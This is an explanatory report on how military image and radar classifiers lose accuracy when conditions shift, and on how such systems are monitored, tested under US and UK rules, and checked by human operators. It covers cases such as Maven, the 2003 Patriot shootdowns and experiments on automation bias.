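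Radar picks up echoes from waves as well as from targets. The wave echoes, called sea clutter, change pattern with wind and swell. The team used 71 recordings, made hourly and each about 65 seconds long. They chose two recordings from each sea state and trained a separate neural network on each recording, giving eight networks. Each network examined one small interval of distance from the radar at a time and decided from 64 successive pulses whether the echo was clutter or came from a target. The team then ran each network on the 70 recordings it had not seen, estimated its error rate without labels, and compared the estimate with the true rate, for 560 comparisons in all.

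These are the average differences between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points:

| Method | Clutter or target | Clutter or one of four target types |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Test errors reweighted by score | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Thresholded optimal transport | 2.2 | 6.2 |

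The team developed the last two methods. The method in the second row gives more weight to test errors whose scores are common in the field.

Zang and colleagues grouped the comparisons into bands by true error rate, averaged within each band, and gave every band equal weight, so their averages do not describe a typical hour. Suppose a method's estimate of a network's error rate is off by 2 points on each of 60 recordings where the network does well, and by 62 points on each of ten where it does badly. The ordinary average is 10.6 points, but the balanced average, with one band for each group, is 32. Balancing makes sense here because a monitor is meant to catch the bad recordings.

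The confidence methods did worst on those recordings. They generally underestimated the error rate, and by more as the true rate rose. The networks seem to have stayed confident while mislabelling echoes, as image classifiers often do under shift. A commander relying on such a monitor would learn about small losses of accuracy but could miss a severe one.

### How the optimal-transport method works

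Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Zang and colleagues use it to compare the network's scores with the proportions of targets and clutter in the training data:

1. Collect the network's scores for all the new echoes.
2. Make a list of labels of the same length, with targets and clutter in their training proportions.
3. Give each echo one label from the list. With two classes, the cost is 1 minus the network's score for that label.
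4. Find the assignment with the lowest average cost. That average is the estimated error rate.

Suppose half the training echoes came from targets. In rough water the network gives ten new echoes these scores for "target":

0.98, 0.97, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01

The network labels two echoes as targets and eight as clutter, all ten with high confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 2.6 per cent. The transport method has to assign five target labels, so three must go to echoes that the network scored at 0.05 or less for "target". Each of those three has a mismatch of at least 0.95, and the average mismatch over all ten echoes is 0.30, which gives an estimated error rate of 30 per cent. If five of the echoes really came from targets and the network's two target labels are right, it has missed three, and the true error rate is also 30 per cent.

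The thresholded version counts the assignments whose cost exceeds a cut-off instead of averaging all the costs. As in thresholded confidence, developers choose the cut-off so that the share of assignments above it matches the known error rate on held-out data. Here three of the ten assignments exceed it, which again gives an estimated error rate of 30 per cent.

The same reasoning leads to a check that needs no scores at all:

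true error rate ≥ ½ × sum over classes of |share of labels − true share|

If half the echoes come from targets but the network labels only a fifth of them as targets, at least 30 per cent of its labels must be wrong. Zang and colleagues proved that their transport estimate of the error rate is never less than half of this minimum, provided the class proportions in the field still match those in training. An error estimate based on average confidence has no such lower bound and can be close to zero however lopsided the labels become.

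The transport estimate of the error rate is also provably never lower than the average-confidence estimate. This helps when a network is overconfident. If the network is underconfident, average confidence already overstates the error rate, and the transport estimate overstates it by at least as much.

### What if the proportions have changed?

The method cannot distinguish a network that misses targets from a sea with fewer targets in it. The following cases assume that half the training echoes came from targets and that the network gives every label a score near 1:

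| Real targets among 100 echoes | Network's labels | True error rate | Transport estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 targets, all correct | 30% | About 30% |
| 20 | 20 targets, all correct | 0% | About 30% |
| 80 | 50 targets, all correct | 30% | About 0% |
| 50 | Every label reversed | 100% | About 0% |

In the second row, the ships have left and the monitor raises a false alarm. The third row is more dangerous. More ships have arrived and the network has missed 30 of them, but the estimate is near zero because the labels happen to match the old proportions. The fourth row is an extreme case, but Zang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss errors of this kind, which swap classes but leave the totals unchanged.

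The assumption probably held well in the experiment, because the same radar observed the same two buoys throughout and the team controlled the simulated target. In a naval war, the number of ships in view may change from hour to hour, and the radar is often used to find that number.

The monitor is also of little use when targets are rare. If one echo in 100 comes from a target, a network that misses every target has an error rate of 1 per cent, which is smaller than the average error of the best method in the study.

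### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on field data without an assumption about the shift that fixes how likely each class is for each image. This holds even with unlimited labelled training data and unlimited unlabelled field data.

Here is an invented case. A classifier labels a vehicle "tank" if the image shows a long barrel, and "truck" otherwise. In its test of 500 tanks and 500 trucks, a barrel was visible on 450 of the tanks, and 100 of the trucks carried a pipe or pole that looked like one. It was therefore wrong 150 times, an error rate of 15 per cent. In the field, 830 of 1,000 images show something like a barrel. At least three explanations fit:

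| What has changed | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The mix of images, but a barrel-like shape is as likely as before to belong to a tank | 17% |
| The share of tanks, now 90%, but tanks and trucks look as they did | 11% |
| The enemy has set out decoys, and every barrel-like shape belongs to one | At least 83% |

The classifier receives the same images and returns the same labels and scores in each case, so no calculation based on these data can distinguish the cases. Someone has to know what changed or find out by direct observation.

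Counting how often the classifier disagrees with a second network trained on the same data does not solve this problem because, as Zang and colleagues point out, the count misses any mistake that both networks make. If both had learned to look for barrels, for example, both would mistake the decoys for real targets, and the count would not include those errors.

### Checking a random sample

The alternative is to pick some of the classifier's labels at random and find out what the objects really were. A random sample needs no assumption about the type of drift, and its precision is easy to calculate. If a share p of the labels is wrong and analysts check n of them, chance typically moves the observed share by:

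√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 50 checks, this is at most seven percentage points. A unit would need, at worst, about 110 to 340 checks to match the average precision of the two transport methods in the two-class test. The result would hold even if the class proportions had changed.

Zang and colleagues note that verifying radar echoes usually takes manual work, several sources and time. An analyst might need a sharper image or a patrol's report, and should ideally decide what the object is before seeing the classifier's label. Some objects will stay unidentified, and if analysts drop them from the sample, the estimated error rate will probably be too low, because objects that are hard for people to identify are often hard for the classifier too.

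A more serious bias arises if analysts check only the objects that the system flagged. In this invented example, snow falls on a district with 1,000 objects, 100 of them tanks:

| | Before the snow | After the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Objects flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Tanks among them | 60 | 27 |
| Precision | 75% | 90% |
| Tanks missed | 40 | 73 |
| Recall | 60% | 27% |

Analysts who checked every flag would conclude that the system had improved, although it now misses nearly three quarters of the tanks. To notice the missed tanks, they also have to sample objects that the system did not flag. If they check 200 of the 970 unflagged objects at random, they should find about 15 tanks, which implies about 73 among all 970. Because of sampling error, the estimate of recall could fall somewhere between 20 and 40 per cent, but that is enough to reveal the drop from 60. For a detector, the sample has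 to consist of patches of ground, because a detector keeps no list of the objects it misses. When tanks are much rarer, the sample has to be much larger.

Checking only the objects that a force has struck is worse still. The system scored those objects highly and people also approved them, so they overstate how often the system is right. The strike may also destroy the evidence, and a damage assessment may cover only whether the weapon hit what it was aimed at. According to Cohen, the first two stages of the assessment at Minab established that US forces had hit the school, but by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence.

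The same bias can carry over into the next version of the model. If developers retrain only on confirmed strikes and flags, the new training set includes the tanks the old model found but not the snow-covered ones it missed.

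## What testing, monitoring and retraining do armed forces require?

Armed forces can reduce these failures by testing a classifier in realistic conditions, stating the conditions in which it works, monitoring it after fielding and retesting each new version. American and British rules call for all four in some form, but none requires confidence scores to match observed accuracy.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers both weapons that select their own targets and weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so it applies to a classifier inside a missile but arguably not to Maven, which gives suggestions to people. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers the operational testing of AI-enabled systems more broadly. It concentrates on supervised learning,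 in which developers train a model on labelled examples, as they do for most classifiers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets out Britain's rules and lists object-recognition software for surveillance among the systems it covers.

Constantin's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the American directive. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, gives the deadline as 90 days, which would have been early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. The manual took effect in December 2024 and has no expiry date. The UK Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936 as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely,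 although the November 2024 edition was due for review within two years.

NATO's public principles are more general and call for testing AI within well-defined uses throughout its life. According to JSP 936, a NATO review board was developing a certification standard in late 2024.

### Four requirements, but no pass mark

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Manual 5000.101 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
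| Realistic testing | Tests in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts | A separate test set, kept from the developers, with familiar and unfamiliar examples | Tests across the stated range, at its edges and beyond it |
| Stated range of valid conditions | Limits of time, place and environment on each attack | Expected bounds of performance, and a record of the model's limitations | A defined and approved range |
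| Monitoring after fielding | A way to notice changes that call for new tests | A monitoring plan, and timely detection of drift | Checks on both the surroundings and the model's performance |
| Retesting after updates | Tests that critical safety features still work | A plan stating which tests each retraining needs | Tests of both old and new behaviour |
| Calibrated scores | Not required | Not required | Not required, but measures of uncertainty recommended |

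JSP 936 is the clearest of the three on the range of valid conditions, which it calls the operational design domain. For a radar classifier, this might be 12 listed vehicle types on open ground, without snow, at depression angles of 30 to 45 degrees. A commander would learn very little from a range such as "land vehicles", because every classifier in the Chinese radar tests lost more than half of its accuracy when the scene changed.

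British developers must also demonstrate that the system behaves safely when an input falls outside its stated range, for example by withholding the label. The classifier can't reliably detect such inputs, because scores for unfamiliarity miss many unlisted objects. A unit can compare the date, the weather and the angle of its own radar with the stated range without using the model, but these checks don't reveal whether a vehicle is of an unlisted type.

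The American manual is more specific about test data, requiring testers to keep a set of examples that shares nothing with the training data and that the developers never see. The set must include inputs unlike the training data, to show how well the model performs when conditions change. The manual does not specify how many such inputs to include or how different they should be, so a test with a handful of snow images might comply. Test planners must also allow for the different results that training the same model twice on the same data can give. This precaution is useful because the classifiers in the US laboratory study varied widely when only their random starting weights differed.

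None of the three texts sets a minimum accuracy or a limit on how far accuracy may fall after fielding. They leave such figures to each programme, which is reasonable, since more errors are acceptable in a system that suggests where to fly a drone than in one that guides a missile. But an outsider can't tell from the rules alone how strict any particular test was.

The rules also allow exceptions. Under the directive, most weapons that select their own targets need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has passed a provision on notification of such waivers, listed in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The cover note to JSP 936 describes the document as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams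 that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

### Proposals to report uncertainty

The manual requires test strategies to include measures "such as accuracy, precision, and recall". Testers can add calibration, but the manual doesn't require it. The manual also mentions "confidence between the user and the DoD system", but this means the user's trust in the system, not a classifier's confidence score.

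JSP 936 says that models "should" provide measures of uncertainty that their various users can understand, but it uses "should" for recommended practice and "must" for requirements. A developer could follow the recommendation by displaying a softmax score of 0.90 without checking whether 90 per cent of labels with that score are correct.

British guidance in JSP 936 also suggests that developers may need to include more examples of a rare class than the real world contains, so that the model learns to recognise it. This is sensible, but it raises the class's prevalence in the training data, so developers who do it also need to recalibrate the scores to the real prevalence.

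In *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), US Air Force major Ayla Reed proposed a military standard that would attach a measure of uncertainty to every piece of data in a digital system. Software would combine these measures as the data moved towards a decision, and commanders would set the level of certainty required for each kind of action. In one of Reed's examples, software identifies spacecraft from infrared data. Above 95 per cent certainty, it updates the official catalogue automatically. Between 75 and 95 per cent, it checks for a match in intercepted signals or sends the result to a person to verify.

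Reed's other main example is a mission commander who has to decide whether to attack a target seen on drone video. The sensor may be faulty, someone may have tampered with the video, or the drone may be looking in the wrong place. Suppose the probabilities that these three things are in order are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.95, and the label on the target has a score of 0.90. If the four are independent, the probability that all is well is:

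0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.83

This is more informative than the 0.90 alone, because it includes risks that the classifier's score leaves out. But it is accurate only if the figures used to calculate it are. If labels scored 0.90 are right just 25 per cent of the time, the true probability is 0.23, but the screen still shows 0.83. The spacecraft rule has the same weakness. If conditions change and only 70 per cent of identifications scored above 0.95 are correct, the software will put 30 errors into the catalogue for every 100 updates, with nobody checking them. A standard of this kind would therefore need to require calibration tests in current conditions as well as the display of a number.

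### An update can fix one condition and break another

Retraining changes weights that the classifier uses for every image, not just for images like the new ones. A model retrained on snow can therefore get worse in summer, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Here is an invented test on 1,000 images:

| | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Summer images correct, of 800 | 736 (92%) | 672 (84%) |
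| Snow images correct, of 200 | 80 (40%) | 160 (80%) |
| All images correct, of 1,000 | 816 (81.6%) | 832 (83.2%) |

The number of errors in summer has doubled, from 64 to 128, but a developer who looked only at the last row would release the new version because overall accuracy has gone up. The usual safeguard is regression testing, in which developers test every new version on the conditions that the old one handled. JSP 936 requires this and gives catastrophic forgetting as a reason. The unit in the example might do best to keep both versions and switch between them with the seasons. The American manual requires testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version if the new one causes problems.

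A new version of a classifier can make different errors from the old one even when its accuracy is the same. Both versions might label 736 summer images correctly, while the new one fails on 50 that the old one got right and succeeds on 50 that the old one got wrong. If the 50 new errors all involve one type of truck, they will mislead analysts who had learned to trust the label for that truck.

Retraining also changes how often labels with a given score are right. Suppose labels scored 0.80 were right 80 per cent of the time before an update and 65 per cent of the time after it. A unit that keeps its threshold at 0.80 now accepts more false labels near the threshold than it agreed to. Developers therefore need to refit the temperature and reconsider the threshold after every update, although none of the three texts states this explicitly.

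A computer can retest a classifier on thousands of stored images overnight, and the manual tells testers to automate as much as possible, but collecting the images is slow. Four seasons, three kinds of terrain and four viewing angles make 48 combinations, so a test set with 100 labelled images of each needs 4,800 images. Even then, if accuracy is around 80 per cent, chance would typically move the measured figure for any one combination by four percentage points. Developers who checked all 48 for a fall in accuracy, using a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, would also expect two or three false alarms.

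Frequent updates also make a test set less reliable. If developers test ten versions on the same stored images and release the one that scores best, part of its lead will be luck. Keeping the images secret from the developers doesn't fully prevent this, because they can still choose a version from the scores alone. The manual lists expanding the independent test set over time as something testing may include, which would help.

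Waiting for better tests also has drawbacks. The American team retrained its models overnight on the Russian column near Kyiv. If it had spent a month testing them first, it would still have been using models not adapted to snow or tanks while the column was on the road. A reasonable compromise is to release an urgent update to analysts who check every label, but keep it out of automatic processes until full testing is finished.

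Under Directive 3000.09, testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data, and later changes must be tested to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a loss of accuracy on trucks in summer counts. A weapon that has already passed the senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those approved. Somebody has to judge whether retraining on 5,000 snow images makes a substantial difference, and a unit that needs the update quickly has a reason to say that it doesn't.

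### The Pentagon's public test tools

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has funded open-source tools for testing image classifiers and detectors through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability programme. Two of the tools deal directly with distribution shift.

DataEval compares collections of images and can find duplicates, which would inflate a test result if they appeared in both the training and test sets. It can also flag unusual images and use methods such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether a new collection differs from an old one. A detected difference does not necessarily mean that the classifier has become less accurate.

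The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters test images to imitate conditions that the developers have not photographed. It can add blur or noise, or simulate the same scene from a different camera or altitude. Testers run the classifier on each altered version and plot its accuracy against the strength of the change. If a programme requires 80 per cent accuracy and the curve drops below that level at an altitude of 4,000 metres, testers can use that altitude as a measured limit in the stated range.

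Such limits are only as realistic as the simulation. Software can convincingly blur a photograph of a tank, but it can't show what an enemy's next decoy will look like. A model of an optical camera also doesn't reproduce how radar echoes from trees and buildings mix with those from a vehicle, so it can't replace radar images from a new scene.

### Fewer testers and faster approval

The manual comes from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests independently of the officials who run weapons programmes. In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ordered it to end its contractor support. Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work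 that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes adequately.

The order did not repeal any test requirement, and the armed services have their own test agencies. But under Directive 3000.09, this office sets the standards for collecting data after fielding and directs much of the retesting after a change. More frequent model updates would give it more of that work.

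Pressure to adopt AI quickly increased in 2026. A Pentagon memo in January called for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", and the June memorandum told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It also revoked some Biden administration restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish states the military reasoning most clearly. It says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational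 decisions.

A 2026 memo on defences against drones shows how faster approval might affect retesting. These defences often use classifiers, for instance to tell drones from birds. According to the Pentagon announcement reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and explain any refusal in writing. They may give temporary approval when tests support a low or manageable risk, and must reuse relevant earlier test data. The armed services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". The memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, says the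 aim is to reform approvals that have historically been slow.

There is a good case for this, because an unprotected base is also at risk while its paperwork is processed, and repeating an identical test adds little. But it is hard to decide which tests would be identical. If the Air Force moves a system unchanged from a desert base in Arizona, where it passed its tests, to the coast of Alaska, the hardware and the task stay the same while the birds, the light and the background change. The announcement doesn't state whether a new background or a retrained model counts as a material change. If officials count only changes to the equipment, they could miss the kind of change that reduced accuracy most in the radar experiments.

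Critics worry that AI weapons could behave unpredictably, endanger soldiers and civilians, and escalate wars. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, identifies a more basic problem, that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. This disagreement affects testing because the definition determines which weapons need senior review. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in June by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write review and verification requirements into law.

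### Do programmes follow the rules?

The best public evidence is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises it. The GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets automatically. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after fielding. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which encourage such monitoring. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field.

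The answers suggest that monitoring is not yet routine, although they cover only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those were at an early stage, when a monitoring plan might not exist yet. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding in the way that the directive and the manual are. The Pentagon division that teaches staff about the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The GAO recommended dealing with the shortage but said that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies.

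### Somalia: did Maven reduce civilian harm?

A programme can follow every rule and still do harm, so its results in war matter more than its compliance. Shabibi looked for evidence in Somalia that Maven had reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates had claimed, and found none.

The US military keeps secret how many of its strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. Shabibi instead relied on Manson's reporting that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. The analysis in effect compares civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival, and harm rose afterwards.

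This can't show that the classifier caused the rise, because other things changed at about the same time. President Trump had relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and US Africa Command's own count of strikes rose from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019. Suppose, for illustration, that strikes killed 14 civilians in 2017 and 19 in 2019. Deaths would have risen by more than a third, even though deaths per strike fell from 0.40 to 0.30. Conversely, if new rules or better intelligence had made strikes safer, they could have hidden harm that the software was causing.

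It is also unclear how much anyone used the software. According to Manson's book, special operators in Somalia found it useless at first and disconnected it, so Maven probably played no part in some strikes after December 2017. Its first models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so a change of country between training and use can't easily explain their early failures.

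Even a complete list of assisted strikes would not isolate classifier error, because analysts can reject a false label before it harms anyone, and a correct label can still lead to civilian deaths, as the case of the van at Barisha illustrates. Investigators would need to know what Maven marked before each strike, what score it gave, what the people watching would have seen without it, and what the object was. They would also need the same records for a sample of objects that nobody attacked, since a list of strikes would not include targets that Maven missed.

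## How do operators use confidence scores, and how should they read them?

An operator who sees a label on a screen can accept it, reject it or look for more evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong label, or to overlook a threat because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

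Operators can cause deaths by rejecting a correct identification as well as by accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

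### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official inquiries have documented the opposite error in detail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot used programmed rules, not a trained classifier, and the inquiries mention no confidence scores. The cases are therefore evidence of how crews treat a machine's label, but not its confidence score.

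Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's IFF equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* summarises the inquiry, and The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) reprints its main findings.

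The programmed rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to match a descending aircraft. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

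Theodore Postol, a missile expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Register that the battery's data recorder had not been running, so there is no reliable record of what the crew saw. He also calculated that the Tornado was flying at less than half the speed of the only anti-radiation missile in the area. If so, checking the Tornado's speed might have exposed the mistake.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before firing. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The officer either did not know or did not remember that this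 would let the batteries, which were in automatic mode, fire. The first available launcher fired, and the missile's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

Rare targets made both errors more likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a period in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have added about four false alarms to the nine real ones. The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and called for more operator control. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an army briefing also recommended operating the system manually.

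Hawley doubts that putting a person at the controls is enough. People are bad at watching a screen for hours and then making a sound decision in one minute. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The army has since taught crews to question the system's identifications, but Hawley says the training is still too short.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

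In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson describes an artillery targeter who used Maven. He was sceptical at first but came round to it. Eventually he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had picked them.

This is a press anecdote about one soldier, and it omits the share of accepted targets that were wrong. Whether it is reasonable to accept almost every target depends on that share, and accepting them would be disastrous if half were wrong. A unit could measure how many errors its targeters catch by adding known false labels to a training exercise. A targeter who accepts 18 of 20 false labels catches only a tenth of the errors, even if he believes he is checking carefully.

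### When does showing a score improve decisions?

An aid's overall reliability is of little use for judging one case, because a user who knows that the aid is right 80 per cent of the time still does not know whether it is right this time. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment with a neural-network-based aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a continuous display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed were better at judging when to trust the aid than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

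In a related icing experiment, Sarter and colleagues found that accurate information improved pilots' handling of ice, but inaccurate information made them do worse than with no aid. The harm was greatest in unfamiliar icing conditions, and it was greater when the display gave instructions than when it described the aircraft's state. A screen that shows "possible tank" may therefore be safer than one that shows "engage", although the experiment did not involve identifying targets.

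People can get better at judging when to trust a model without making better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker practised on 20 records and then judged 40 more, first alone and then with the option of using a model's answer. Some workers also saw the model's confidence score, shown as how often the model was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated.

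The scores changed behaviour in the right direction. Workers who saw them used the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, and seemed to use it less when confidence was below 60 per cent. Without scores, workers relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. But workers' final answers were no more accurate with scores than without.

The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both the workers and the model. Workers alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent. The workers were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so even when a low score correctly indicated that the model was less reliable, their own guess was no better.

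The same could happen with images of vehicles. Suppose a classifier is right on 55 of 100 images with low confidence scores, and an analyst is right on 50 of them. Handing these images to the analyst loses five correct answers. If the analyst also has infrared images and gets 80 right, handing them over gains 25. A low score is most useful when the person who receives it has better information than the classifier, or can get it.

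Explanations did not help either. Zhang and colleagues showed another nine workers which attributes had influenced the model's answer, and found no improvement in trust or accuracy. That group was very small, but *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result. Its participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, although they had become more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. If that figure held for these questions, they would have done much better by copying every answer.

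### Coloured borders and confident mistakes

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has studied a task closer to checking target labels, although its participants were civilians. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, presented by Harris, Capiola and colleagues at the 2025 Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, describes an experiment with 130 online participants. They saw screens of 15 animal pictures, each labelled by a model trained to recognise only cats and dogs. A green border meant a confidence score of at least 80 per cent, and a yellow border meant a lower one. Participants had 18 seconds per screen, or 1.2 seconds per picture, to correct the model's mistakes.

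Every screen had five wrong labels, all with yellow borders. For half the participants, the model had confused cats with dogs. For the rest, it had labelled other animals, such as squirrels, as cats or dogs.

| Type of error | Errors corrected, of 5 | Average time per correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs confused | 4.57 | 9.6 seconds |
| Animals outside the model's classes | 4.25 | 9.1 seconds |

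Participants understood the model better when its mistakes involved unlisted animals, but they caught slightly fewer of those mistakes. Harris and colleagues suggest that the reliable warnings made people complacent, but say the difference may be due to chance. Even when every error was marked, people missed between 9 and 15 per cent of them. Some also checked the green pictures because they didn't trust the model, and so lost the time that the colours should have saved.

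No wrong label had a green border, so this experiment could not measure the effect of confident mistakes. Harris and colleagues summarise earlier work that did, in which people performed worst and took longest to decide with models that were often wrong but showed high confidence. In another comparison, people did better and decided faster with a calibrated model than with one that gave high scores to everything.

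Together with the income experiment, these results suggest that a score is worth showing when it directs people's attention to cases they can judge better than the machine. People had that advantage with the yellow-bordered pictures, because almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, but the workers who predicted incomes did not. Badly calibrated scores direct attention away from the machine's mistakes.

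### Are soldiers less prone to automation bias?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on a military-type task, asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether drawings of aircraft showed friendly or enemy planes. Each person completed five practice rounds and ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most test rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

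People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, they switched slightly more often when the task was harder (by 3.5 percentage points) and when they read that the AI had been extensively tested (by 1.7). Those who had done well in the practice rounds switched less. People with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it more than those who knew very little or a great deal. A short introductory course might therefore increase misplaced trust, although the experiment did not test training.

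Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. These are the results for the easier rounds, in which people could work out the right answer for themselves:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
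| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The public did little better than guessing when practising, so they had more reason to take advice. However, the estimates in the third row adjust for practice results, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were all in the United States.

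Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that both groups often rejected good advice, but the result may reflect how rounds were counted. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected it.

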